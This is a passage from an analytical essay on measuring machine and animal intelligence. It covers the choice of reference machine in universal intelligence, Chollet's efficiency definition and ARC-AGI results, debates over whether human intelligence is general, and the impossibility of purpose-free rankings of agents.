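Nobody would pick these machines for a real test, so defenders of the measure can reply that only natural machines count, but it is hard to define "natural". One proposal requires that the candidate and some accepted machine can each simulate the other using a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter point out that this leaves the same problem in choosing the accepted machine.

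Their figures also suggest that the requirement is too weak. With the threshold set at 0.01, the machine that threatens disobedient agents can run the accepted machine's programs with an interpreter of about seven bits. The interpreter for the opposite direction has to describe the favoured policy, but a policy of "do nothing" takes very few bits.

In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to find natural machines without starting from an accepted one. He considered a process that hops at random between universal machines, where a hop from one machine to another is more probable if the first can simulate the second with a shorter interpreter. If the hops settled into a stable pattern, the machines visited most often would be the natural ones, but Müller proved that no stable pattern exists.

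*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer to the same problem. If some class of machines is especially suitable for learning from experience, the machines in it must not be able to give arbitrary weights to other machines. This condition rules out some candidates but doesn't identify the best one.

Even though no machine is uniquely natural, sensible choices of machine may still give some of the same results. Experiments are needed to determine how much the results differ.

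### Testing agents on random programs

Legg and Veness turned the formula into a test by generating programs at random. If each bit comes from a coin toss, a given n-bit program appears with probability 2^(−n), so the sampling applies the weights automatically. They then ran an agent in each environment and averaged its rewards. This avoids calculating K, but an environment's weight now comes from every program that produces it, not just the shortest.

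Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and they added an instruction for producing random output. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a turn, since some would never have stopped. They also ran every program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

Besides the random agent, they tested one that tracked only the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard learning algorithm called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials, all scored lower. MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others because it learned slowly, and the rest kept their order. Giving MC-AIXI more time to search for good actions consistently raised its score.

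The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapped the order of its outputs. This is encouraging, but these are small changes to one machine, and they describe the result as a single data point. Basing the machine on Lisp would favour environments with a list structure, while basing it on Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. The agents were also general learners of increasing power, so their order was easy to guess. Ranking a specialist like Deep Blue, or two learners with different strengths, would have been a harder test.

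### Language models as reference machines

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses three language models as reference machines. It tests whether AI models can continue sequences such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, the first letters of the chemical elements. A minimal computer would need a long program to produce this sequence, but a language model has already learned the elements, so a hint like "chemical elements" can be enough.

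The complexity of a puzzle depends on the lowest-scoring hint that lets the reference model continue the sequence correctly. Hernández-Orallo scores a hint by adding its length in bits to the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes while running it. The length in bits is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the hint's words, given the sequence. This version of complexity, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in 1973, counts a short but slow program as complex and, unlike K, is computable.

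Fifty-one puzzles passed all the checks with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, as the reference machine. Twelve AI models then tried them and solved the more complex puzzles less often (a correlation of -0.79). For the ten models that Epoch AI also rates, ability on the test correlated at 0.76 with Epoch's index.

Hernández-Orallo repeated the exercise with two other small models as reference machines. The table gives the complexity, in bits, at which each model's estimated success rate falls to one third.

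| Model tested | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 190 | 283 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 182 | 266 | 177 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 171 | 244 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 165 | 238 | 174 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 105 | 153 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94 | 160 | 125 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first on all three machines, and the top four models always beat the bottom two. But Fable ranks above Gemini 3.8 Flash only on Phi-4, and the order of the bottom two on Qwen3-14B is reversed on the other two machines. With only 32 to 51 puzzles per machine, chance could explain these differences.

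Hernández-Orallo describes the scale as a ratio scale, but only some ratios stay about the same across machines. Sol's threshold is about 1.8 times Haiku's on every machine, but it is 2.0 times Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's on one machine and 1.4 times on another. The four highest figures on the Qwen3-8B machine are extrapolations, because that machine's hardest puzzle was only 190 bits.

Sensible machines can therefore give the same result for large gaps but different results for small ones. However, these three have a lot in common because they all learned from human text. The puzzles also involve no actions with lasting consequences, where Leike and Hutter found the choice of machine most damaging. Legg and Hutter had criticised an earlier version of the test on similar grounds, arguing that a better test would have the agent solve problems by interacting with an environment.

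### Too much weight on simple worlds

Even with an agreed machine, success in any particular complex environment adds almost nothing to an agent's score. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add about 10^(−301). The weights sum to at most 1, so a finite list of environments must account for 99.9% of the total weight.

Complex environments count for more as a group, because there are so many of them. In Legg and Veness's sample, over 60% of programs were longer than ten symbols, and many environments with about 30 symbols looked incomprehensible to them. But 30 symbols is only about 100 bits, far too few to describe a hospital or a parliament.

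Genewein and colleagues concede that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for an AI system that has to be useful in ours. They say they don't use the score literally and only want a formal basis for the idea that intelligence continues beyond the human level. They mention limiting the tasks to those "of current and future human interest", though a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Choosing a reference machine that favours such tasks would be less restrictive. Legg and Veness similarly imagined a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Either change would make the test more useful, but people would then be choosing which worlds matter, as the designers of IQ tests do.

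*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of the attempt to judge decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight. The razor is more convincing as advice to a learner than as a way to weight environments. A doctor may reasonably try the simplest diagnosis first, but judging doctors almost entirely on the simplest cases would be a poor test of their skill.

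### Rewards and computing costs

The formula also takes rewards as given. In people, reward is partly internal, like the pain of touching something hot. Legg and Hutter accept that a more accurate framework would have a separate system for judging how well the agent is doing. They don't let the agent control its own rewards, because the perfect agent would then award itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

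An agent that doesn't care about the reward gets a low score however capable it is. The extreme case is an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's twin sister. It understands its environments as well as AIXI does, and reversing every reward would make it a maximiser, yet it has the lowest score of all. Legg and Hutter can answer that they measure success at the goal they set, and that intelligence an agent never applies to any goal can't be observed. That is a fair defence of the measure as a guide to useful machines, but it is less convincing for animals and people, who often pursue goals other than the tester's.

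The formula doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent can score arbitrarily close to AIXI by looking up AIXI's early actions in a large enough table, much like Block's conversation machine. Legg and Hutter accept this, and call limits on resources "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

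The example supports leaving efficiency out of the definition, but anyone paying for the computing will also want to know how efficient an agent is. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) contrasts the measure with AIXItl, Hutter's version of AIXI that limits both the length of the programs it considers and their running time per turn. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) studies the energy that intelligent systems use, treating the algorithm and its hardware as a single system. To make intelligence measurable, it replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each weighted for difficulty. Someone must then choose the tasks and their weights, as for an ordinary benchmark index.

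## Intelligence as efficient learning, and whether humans are general

Legg and Hutter's measure depends on how well an agent performs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed measuring how efficiently an agent becomes good at tasks it wasn't prepared for. He argues that skill alone is little evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or adding training data.

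Deep Blue's programmers built in most of what it needed to play chess. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2, instead relied on data from the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of it opening to the public, players well below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. Chollet thinks this difference explains why people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine has mastered it. In his view, the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to its programmers.

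### The definition as a formula

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a chosen range of tasks, which he calls a scope. His full formula also averages over the different courses of training an agent might receive. Without that step, it is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × G / (P + E)]

The value of a task is how much the examiner cares about it. P stands for prior knowledge, E for experience and G for generalisation difficulty. Chollet measures all three against the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough. P is the share of that information the agent has before it starts. E adds up the useful information that each round of practice offers and the agent hasn't yet absorbed, so a lesson counts again every time the agent needs it repeated. G is the share still missing given only the agent's starting knowledge and the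 simplest program that gets every practice example right. If that simple program also works on new cases, G is zero and the task needs no generalisation.

Suppose two agents learn a card game whose shortest good program is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 400 of those bits, and ten practice examples supply the other 600, at 60 bits each. The fast learner absorbs each example the first time, so its experience is 0.6. The slow learner absorbs an example only at the sixth showing, so its experience is 3.6. A shortcut that handles only the ten examples would lack 200 of the 1,000 bits, which makes G 0.2. Both agents end up playing equally well, and so does a third agent whose programmer built in the whole solution. With value and skill set to 1, they score as follows:

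| Agent | P | E | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Slow learner | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Preprogrammed player | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow learner needed six times as much practice but scored a quarter as high, rather than a sixth, because both learners also relied on the same starting knowledge. The preprogrammed player scores zero despite its skill, so the formula is useful only for tasks that are new to the agent. Such tasks are hard to find for a language model trained on much of the web.

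Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, since they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet recommends a simpler comparison between agents with similar starting knowledge. The examiner fixes the tasks and the level of skill, then sees which agent needs less experience to reach that level. Computing time and energy don't count, though he lists them as possible additions. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a single absolute scale, because he thinks any measure of intelligence needs a defined range of tasks, and that researchers can currently assess only the range relevant to people.

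Chollet doesn't present this as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive idea reduces to it. The example of a mathematician who learns new subjects slowly but eventually proves theorems that no quick learner can supports this doubt.

### Three versions of a test

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The test-taker works out the rule and draws the "after" grid for a new case. The puzzles assume only what psychologists think people know from birth or soon after: that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers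 couldn't prepare for them.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the grids but made the puzzles harder for programs that try huge numbers of candidate rules. Many of the puzzles combine several rules.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games that have no instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs in a game it has never seen. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. *Schema* (2026) describes the penalty for using more actions as quadratic, so an AI system that needs twice as many as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level. This version is closer to Chollet's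 definition than the first two because it measures how much experience each test-taker uses, instead of giving them all the same few examples.

### Scores and costs

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the leading models all scored below 1%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. The results that ARC Prize lists for later models show how quickly this changed:

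| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
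| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one of these models, Astra, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed 52% fewer actions per level on average. Astra was run at its highest effort setting, with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way even after machines could finish the games.

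Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. Memory mattered more to Astra's score than effort did. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including none. With the standard software, which kept only the notes the model wrote, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

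Far cheaper systems have also improved on the older puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the contest that ended in December. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Contest entries can spend at most $50 on computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

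### Whether a solved test measured intelligence

Scores on a good test of learning should rise as models get better at learning, so a high score doesn't discredit the test. But scores would also rise if developers had trained models heavily for the task, as Chollet warned they could. Anyone can study the public puzzles and write programs that generate thousands of similar ones to train on. An ARC score is the "skill" in his formula. It controls for practice during the test but not for what a model learned in training, which outsiders can't measure.

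Some narrow systems do surprisingly well on the ARC tests. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small model trained from scratch on only ARC puzzles for 67 cents. It scored 44% on the first version's public puzzles and 7% on the second's. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network and scored 13% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. These results support the worry in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the tests measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

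The scores of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small support the same conclusion. They are level on the first version's grid puzzles and about two percentage points apart on the second's, but on the third version's games Sonnet scores 72% and Inkling under 3%. Differences in testing software may explain part of the gap. Even so, if the grid puzzles measured a general ability to learn new tasks, two models that solve them almost equally well shouldn't differ so much at learning new games.

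ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence, because Astra did learn unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical person. But action counts don't measure how much a model computes between moves or how many similar games it met in training. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system has artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of ordinary life. Such a test can therefore reveal a gap between a system and people if the system scores low, but it can't rule out other gaps.

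### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that the term really means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough lines of play in memory. He thinks people seem general to themselves only because "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine", as quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025).

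LeCun has also used a counting argument. If an eye sends the brain a million signals, each on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into two classes. A brain can compute only a tiny fraction of these classifications.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains, like Turing machines, can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

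Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that what brains could do with unlimited resources is irrelevant. With finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards.

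Both sides use an argument that proves too much, because it applies to every possible agent. Almost all of the functions LeCun counts have no pattern, so no agent could learn them except by storing every case. This limit doesn't show that people in particular are specialised. The no-free-lunch theorems mean that every learner has to favour some possibilities from the start. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that a learner that favours short programs does nearly as well as any computable method, apart from an allowance for that method's prior knowledge. A learner can therefore favour some possibilities and still learn a very wide range of things.

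Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is no more informative. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program, but it wasn't a general intelligence.

The chess example is about how well people do at one task, not how many tasks they can do. Carlsen could learn to cook or speak Portuguese, and the programs that beat him at chess can't. Chollet has better evidence that people are specialised. They are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two problems are mathematically similar, but only the first resembles navigation.

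Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general "only in a limited sense", and compares it to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved on the savanna but can also swim lakes and climb Everest, though they wouldn't survive on Venus. Goldfeder and colleagues call limited generality a contradiction in terms, but ordinary English allows it, since a general store doesn't stock everything. Anyone who calls intelligence general does need to specify the range of tasks they mean. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies which tasks are likely to come up.

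Once the range of tasks is explicit, the two sides agree on most of the facts. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn a wide range of things. They want AI researchers to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to beat people at anything people do and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Much like Chollet, they would measure it by speed of learning, but they wouldn't treat human performance as the standard. They don't specify which tasks count as useful, so someone still has to choose which tasks to include.

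### Generality without a general factor, and the reverse

Generality is the breadth of tasks one agent can handle, whereas the general factor, g, is a property of a population. Krakauer notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities rather than the number of abilities. The two meanings are easy to confuse.

Suppose three chess computers take tests of chess, vocabulary and navigation. The first scores 90, 10 and 5, the second 92, 12 and 7, and the third, which has the fastest processor, 94, 14 and 9. Every pair of tests has a correlation of exactly 1, and a single factor accounts for all the variance. This population has the strongest possible g, but each computer can do little except play chess. Correlations don't show this because they don't depend on the average score on each test.

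Now suppose eight agents take three pass-or-fail tests, and each of the eight possible combinations of results occurs once. Every correlation between the tests is zero, so there is no general factor, even though one agent passed all three.

A milder version of the second case occurs in real data. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, gave 496 people 23 maze puzzles. No factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, but some individuals were very general.

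### A measure for a single agent

Their measure of generality asks whether an agent solves all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty. It starts with a difficulty, h, for each task, preferably one that doesn't depend on who takes the test. Let p(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. Its capability, C, is the area under the curve of p(h), and its spread is

S = √(2∫h·p(h)dh − C²)

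Generality is 1/S. If an agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore also use a normalised version that runs from -1 to 1. For tasks with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10, three agents with equal capability can have very different generality:

| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
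|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 7.1 | -1 |

The second agent might solve every number puzzle and no word puzzle. The measure detects such specialisation without anyone first sorting the tasks into kinds.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured the capability and generality of 48 people and 12 computer programs that had to complete series of letters. Two programs that looked only for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series and failed on easy ones with a different pattern. On a test of learning from rewards, however, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability. In most of the data sets, capability and generality were only weakly related.

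The measure depends on how researchers define difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify flowers, a type of decision tree was the most general under one definition, but a different method did better under another. If they had judged difficulty by how many agents fail, the three chess computers would have made chess look easy and vocabulary hard, and each computer would have seemed more general than it is.

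How difficulty is measured also affects the dispute over whether people are general. Walking across a crowded room takes far more computation than multiplying two ten-digit numbers, but people find the walk easy and can hardly do the multiplication in their heads. If difficulty is measured by computation, people succeed at hard tasks and fail at easy ones, so their generality is low, as LeCun would expect. Their generality is much higher if difficulty is measured by what people find hard.

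## Ranking agents of different kinds

Capability and generality describe one agent at a time. To put a dog, a person and a machine in one order, someone must also compare their results, and there is a short argument that no such order is independent of a purpose:

1. An agent's performance is a profile, with a score for each task.
2. When neither of two agents dominates the other, their order depends on the weight of each task.
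3. Agents of different kinds rarely dominate one another.
4. No facts about the agents or the tasks determine the weights.
5. Therefore, any ranking of agents of different kinds depends on someone's purpose.

Suppose a dog, a firefighter and a camera drone with a loudspeaker are looking for earthquake survivors. They might finish in this order on three tasks:

| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
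| Finding people under rubble | Dog | Firefighter | Drone |
| Questioning neighbours | Firefighter | Drone | Dog |
| Searching open ground | Drone | Dog | Firefighter |

Nobody can say which searcher is best overall without deciding how much each task matters.

Profiles differ on mental tasks, and not only in abilities such as smell that hardly count as intelligence. Experimenters have found pigeons better than people at recognising rotated shapes, a standard kind of IQ question, though pigeons cannot do algebra. This is evidence against the view that intelligence is a single ability behind the profile and that senses and limbs account for the differences.

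### No agent dominates in every environment

Leike and Hutter proved an extreme version of the claim that dominance is rare. Across all computable environments, no policy dominates any other. Even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest universal intelligence, doesn't dominate an agent that never does anything.

To prove this, they suppose that a strong policy dominates a weak one. The two must then choose different actions after some history (a run of observations, rewards and actions) that fits both. An environment can reproduce this history and then give the agent the full reward on every later turn if it does what the weak policy would do, and nothing ever again if it doesn't. Both policies get the same reward until they diverge, after which the weak one gets the full reward and the strong one gets nothing. The strong policy does worse in this environment, so it doesn't dominate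 the weak one.

Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". A program for a buddy environment only needs to store a finite history and a single action, so the proof works even for policies that no computer could run. Each buddy environment also has a finite number of states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments. Universal intelligence can still rank AIXI above an idle agent, but only by weighting the environments, and the weights depend on the reference machine.

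### Limiting the tasks or choosing the weights

Buddy environments are contrived, so one might naturally reply that only tasks that occur in our world should count. The proof then no longer applies, but an agent still rarely dominates one of a different kind. For example, a person does not dominate a thermostat, because the thermostat is better at keeping a room at 20 degrees all night.

Weighting each task by how often it comes up in the world would produce different weights for different agents. A bat has to catch insects in the dark every night, which an accountant never has to do. The weights also depend on how someone divides up the tasks. Listing addition, subtraction, multiplication and division separately gives arithmetic four times the weight it would have as one task.

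The g loadings of tests are another candidate, but each set comes from one population. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues similarly point out that standard statistical estimates of ability aren't properly comparable between populations, even when both take the same battery. Pooling the populations wouldn't help, because the loadings would then depend on how many people and how many pigeons took the tests.

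A purpose does determine weights. If all the survivors are under rubble, the dog ranks first, even for people who dislike dogs. This reply is consistent with the argument's conclusion, and it means that people with different purposes need different rankings. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) applies the point to language models, whose users may want creativity or conciseness. Suppose 60% of users prefer three models and 40% prefer three others. A majority ranking would put the larger group's favourites in the top three places, and a user from the smaller group who tried only those would not find a model they liked.

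Another option is to accept a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. It can still rank more pairs than dominance does. Suppose one agent leads another by 10 points on 99 tasks and trails by 10 on one. The second agent ranks higher only if that one task counts more than 99 times as much as each of the others, which few purposes would justify. In the first section's example of three tests, a weight of 1.375 was enough to reverse the order of A and B. People who agree on a range of reasonable weights can rank every pair whose order stays the same throughout that range.

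For advanced AI, the most important reply is that a system better than people at everything they care about would rank above them however the tasks were weighted. This is correct for that list of tasks, but the list reflects human interests, and the ranking could depend on the weights again if people were better at even one task. Neither point would make much difference to people whose jobs the system could do.

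The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that even the case for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, can be made without a measure of intelligence. It depends on an ability, such as programming, that helps a system create others with more of the same ability, and on that ability going together with others that people care about, such as science. Researchers can investigate both conditions without ranking all agents, so the argument against a universal ranking gives no reason to think that AI can't surpass people.

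### Tasks as voters

A ranking might avoid weights by giving each task one vote. In the earthquake example, the dog beats the firefighter on two of the three tasks, the firefighter beats the drone on two, and the drone beats the dog on two. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, and none of the three ranks first. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have problems too. Suppose that there are at least three agents and a finite number of tasks, at least two, and that each task supplies only an order. No rule can meet all these conditions for every possible set of orders:

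- The result is a complete order without cycles.
- If every task puts A above B, so does the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- No single task decides every comparison.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Many benchmarks instead rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that each one wins, and this fails the third. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks, to which a fourth model, S, arrives late:

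| Number of tasks | Order before S | Order after S |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

At first P and Q tie with 10 wins each, and R has 7. Once S joins, Q leads P by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of P and Q on each task hasn't changed.

Zhang and Hardt looked for the same effect in eleven real benchmarks. They took the top fifth of the models on each and searched for the weaker models that would most change the order of the top models when added. On more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the length of the ranking. Seven of the benchmarks had only 26 models, though, so the top fifth was about five models and half the length of the ranking was only two places.

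Cycles also occur in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared three older models on formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

But Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, and real rankings are often more regular. If the models can be arranged on a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each criterion has a best point and results get worse on both sides, majority voting with an odd number of criteria never produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues tested small groups of models on 57 subjects with many combinations of criteria. Majority voting gave a coherent order in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. It did so in 81% of cases when two of three criteria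 concerned efficiency and one concerned accuracy.

When a cycle does occur, they suggest publishing a shortlist, the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it. This is a sensible way to accept a partial order, but it doesn't remove the need for weights, because someone has to choose the criteria. If the logic comparison had included two more measures of accuracy that gave the same order, accuracy would have had three of the five votes, and the cycle would have disappeared, with GPT-4 in first place.

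### When scores have comparable units

Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings, and averaging numerical scores meets all four of its conditions. How A and B rank by average depends only on their own scores, so adding another agent can't change their order.

An average makes sense only if a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another. Suppose the drone searches two more hectares than the dog, and the dog finds three more people than the drone. Adding these leads puts the dog ahead by one, but if the examiner measures land in square metres, the drone wins by almost 20,000. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds for numerical scores if one voter's units can't be compared with another's.

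If every task had a true zero, an examiner could multiply the scores instead of adding them, and the agents would rank the same in any units. But multiplying is also a choice of weights, because doubling the area searched would then count exactly as much as doubling the number of people found.

Zhang and Hardt also tested seven benchmarks that average scores across tasks. They replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which preserves the expected order of the models on that task but shrinks the gaps between them. This affects the overall ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight. The more the order of models differed from task to task, the more such changes could alter the overall ranking (a correlation of 0.96). On the most affected benchmark, a leaderboard of open models, the changes reversed the order of 54% of all pairs of models.

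That figure is a worst case, since the researchers searched for the most damaging changes and could randomise about 99% of a task's answers. The relationship is expected, because when a strong general factor makes all the tasks produce similar rankings, almost any weights give a similar overall order. Researchers ranking agents of different kinds can't rely on such a factor unless they can show that one spans them all.

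### Infinitely many environments

Arrow's theorem also assumes a finite number of voters. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, takes advantage of this by letting infinitely many environments vote on which of two agents is more intelligent. An ultrafilter is a rule that sorts every possible group of environments into winning and losing groups:

- Of any group and the environments outside it, exactly one wins.
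- Any group that contains a winning group also wins.
- The environments that two winning groups share form a winning group.

Agent A is more intelligent than agent B if A earns more reward in every environment of some winning group. This ranking can't contain a cycle. If A beats B throughout one winning group and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C in every environment the two groups share, and those shared environments also form a winning group.

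With a finite number of environments, the same rules make a single environment decide every comparison. If eight environments are split into two groups of four, one group must win. When that group is split into pairs, one pair must win, and splitting that pair leaves one environment. It would be a poor test, because an agent could match any other agent's total reward there by blindly repeating a fixed list of actions. With infinitely many environments, the splitting does not have to reach a single one.

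The method is elegant, but nobody can use it to rank real agents. Ultrafilters without a deciding environment provably exist, but no one can construct an explicit example. Under such an ultrafilter, test results from any finite number of environments have no effect on the ranking. The method also ignores the size of a lead, so earning 10,000 more than a rival in an environment counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by arguing that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by a constant gives an equivalent environment.

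The method also does not remove the choice of weights. If agent A does better in infinitely many environments and agent B does better in infinitely many others, A ranks higher under some ultrafilters and B ranks higher under others. Alexander describes the ultrafilter as a "catch-all parameter" for hidden choices, such as how much risk an agent should take.

### The ladder of species

Aristotle arranged living things on a ladder with humans at the top, and psychologists still used a version of it in the 20th century. In 1958 the American psychologist Harry Harlow suggested that animals' success on learning tasks would roughly match their positions on an evolutionary scale.

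William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this idea in 1969. Evolution is a branching tree, and living species are at the ends of its branches. Dewey (2007) summarises their argument with the line "No cat ever descended from a rat", so there is no reason to expect a rat's mind to be an early version of a cat's. Hodos and Campbell removed the main reason to believe in a single order, but they didn't prove that there is none. Mountains can be ranked by height even though they have no common line of descent. The psychologist Greenberg replied that improvement through evolution remains a useful idea, and defended a modified ladder based on levels of complexity. That would require a single measure of complexity, which raises the problem of weights again.

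Experiments had already suggested that a species can be good at some kinds of learning and poor at others. In the 1960s M. E. Bitterman gave animals problems in which the rewarded choice kept switching. Rats adjusted faster with practice, while fish didn't. Turtles improved when choosing between places but not when choosing between things that looked different. Later experimenters got goldfish to improve by changing the training conditions, so the difference between rats and fish was less clear than it had seemed.

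Such cases led the British psychologist Euan Macphail to propose in the 1980s that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates" apart from humans (quoted in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, 2021). He thought that human intelligence was superior because of language. His paper *Vertebrate Intelligence* considers two other explanations for the lack of proven differences. Researchers may have made too many excuses for animals that failed, or species may learn in such specialised ways that nobody can properly compare them. Macphail found the evidence for both unconvincing.

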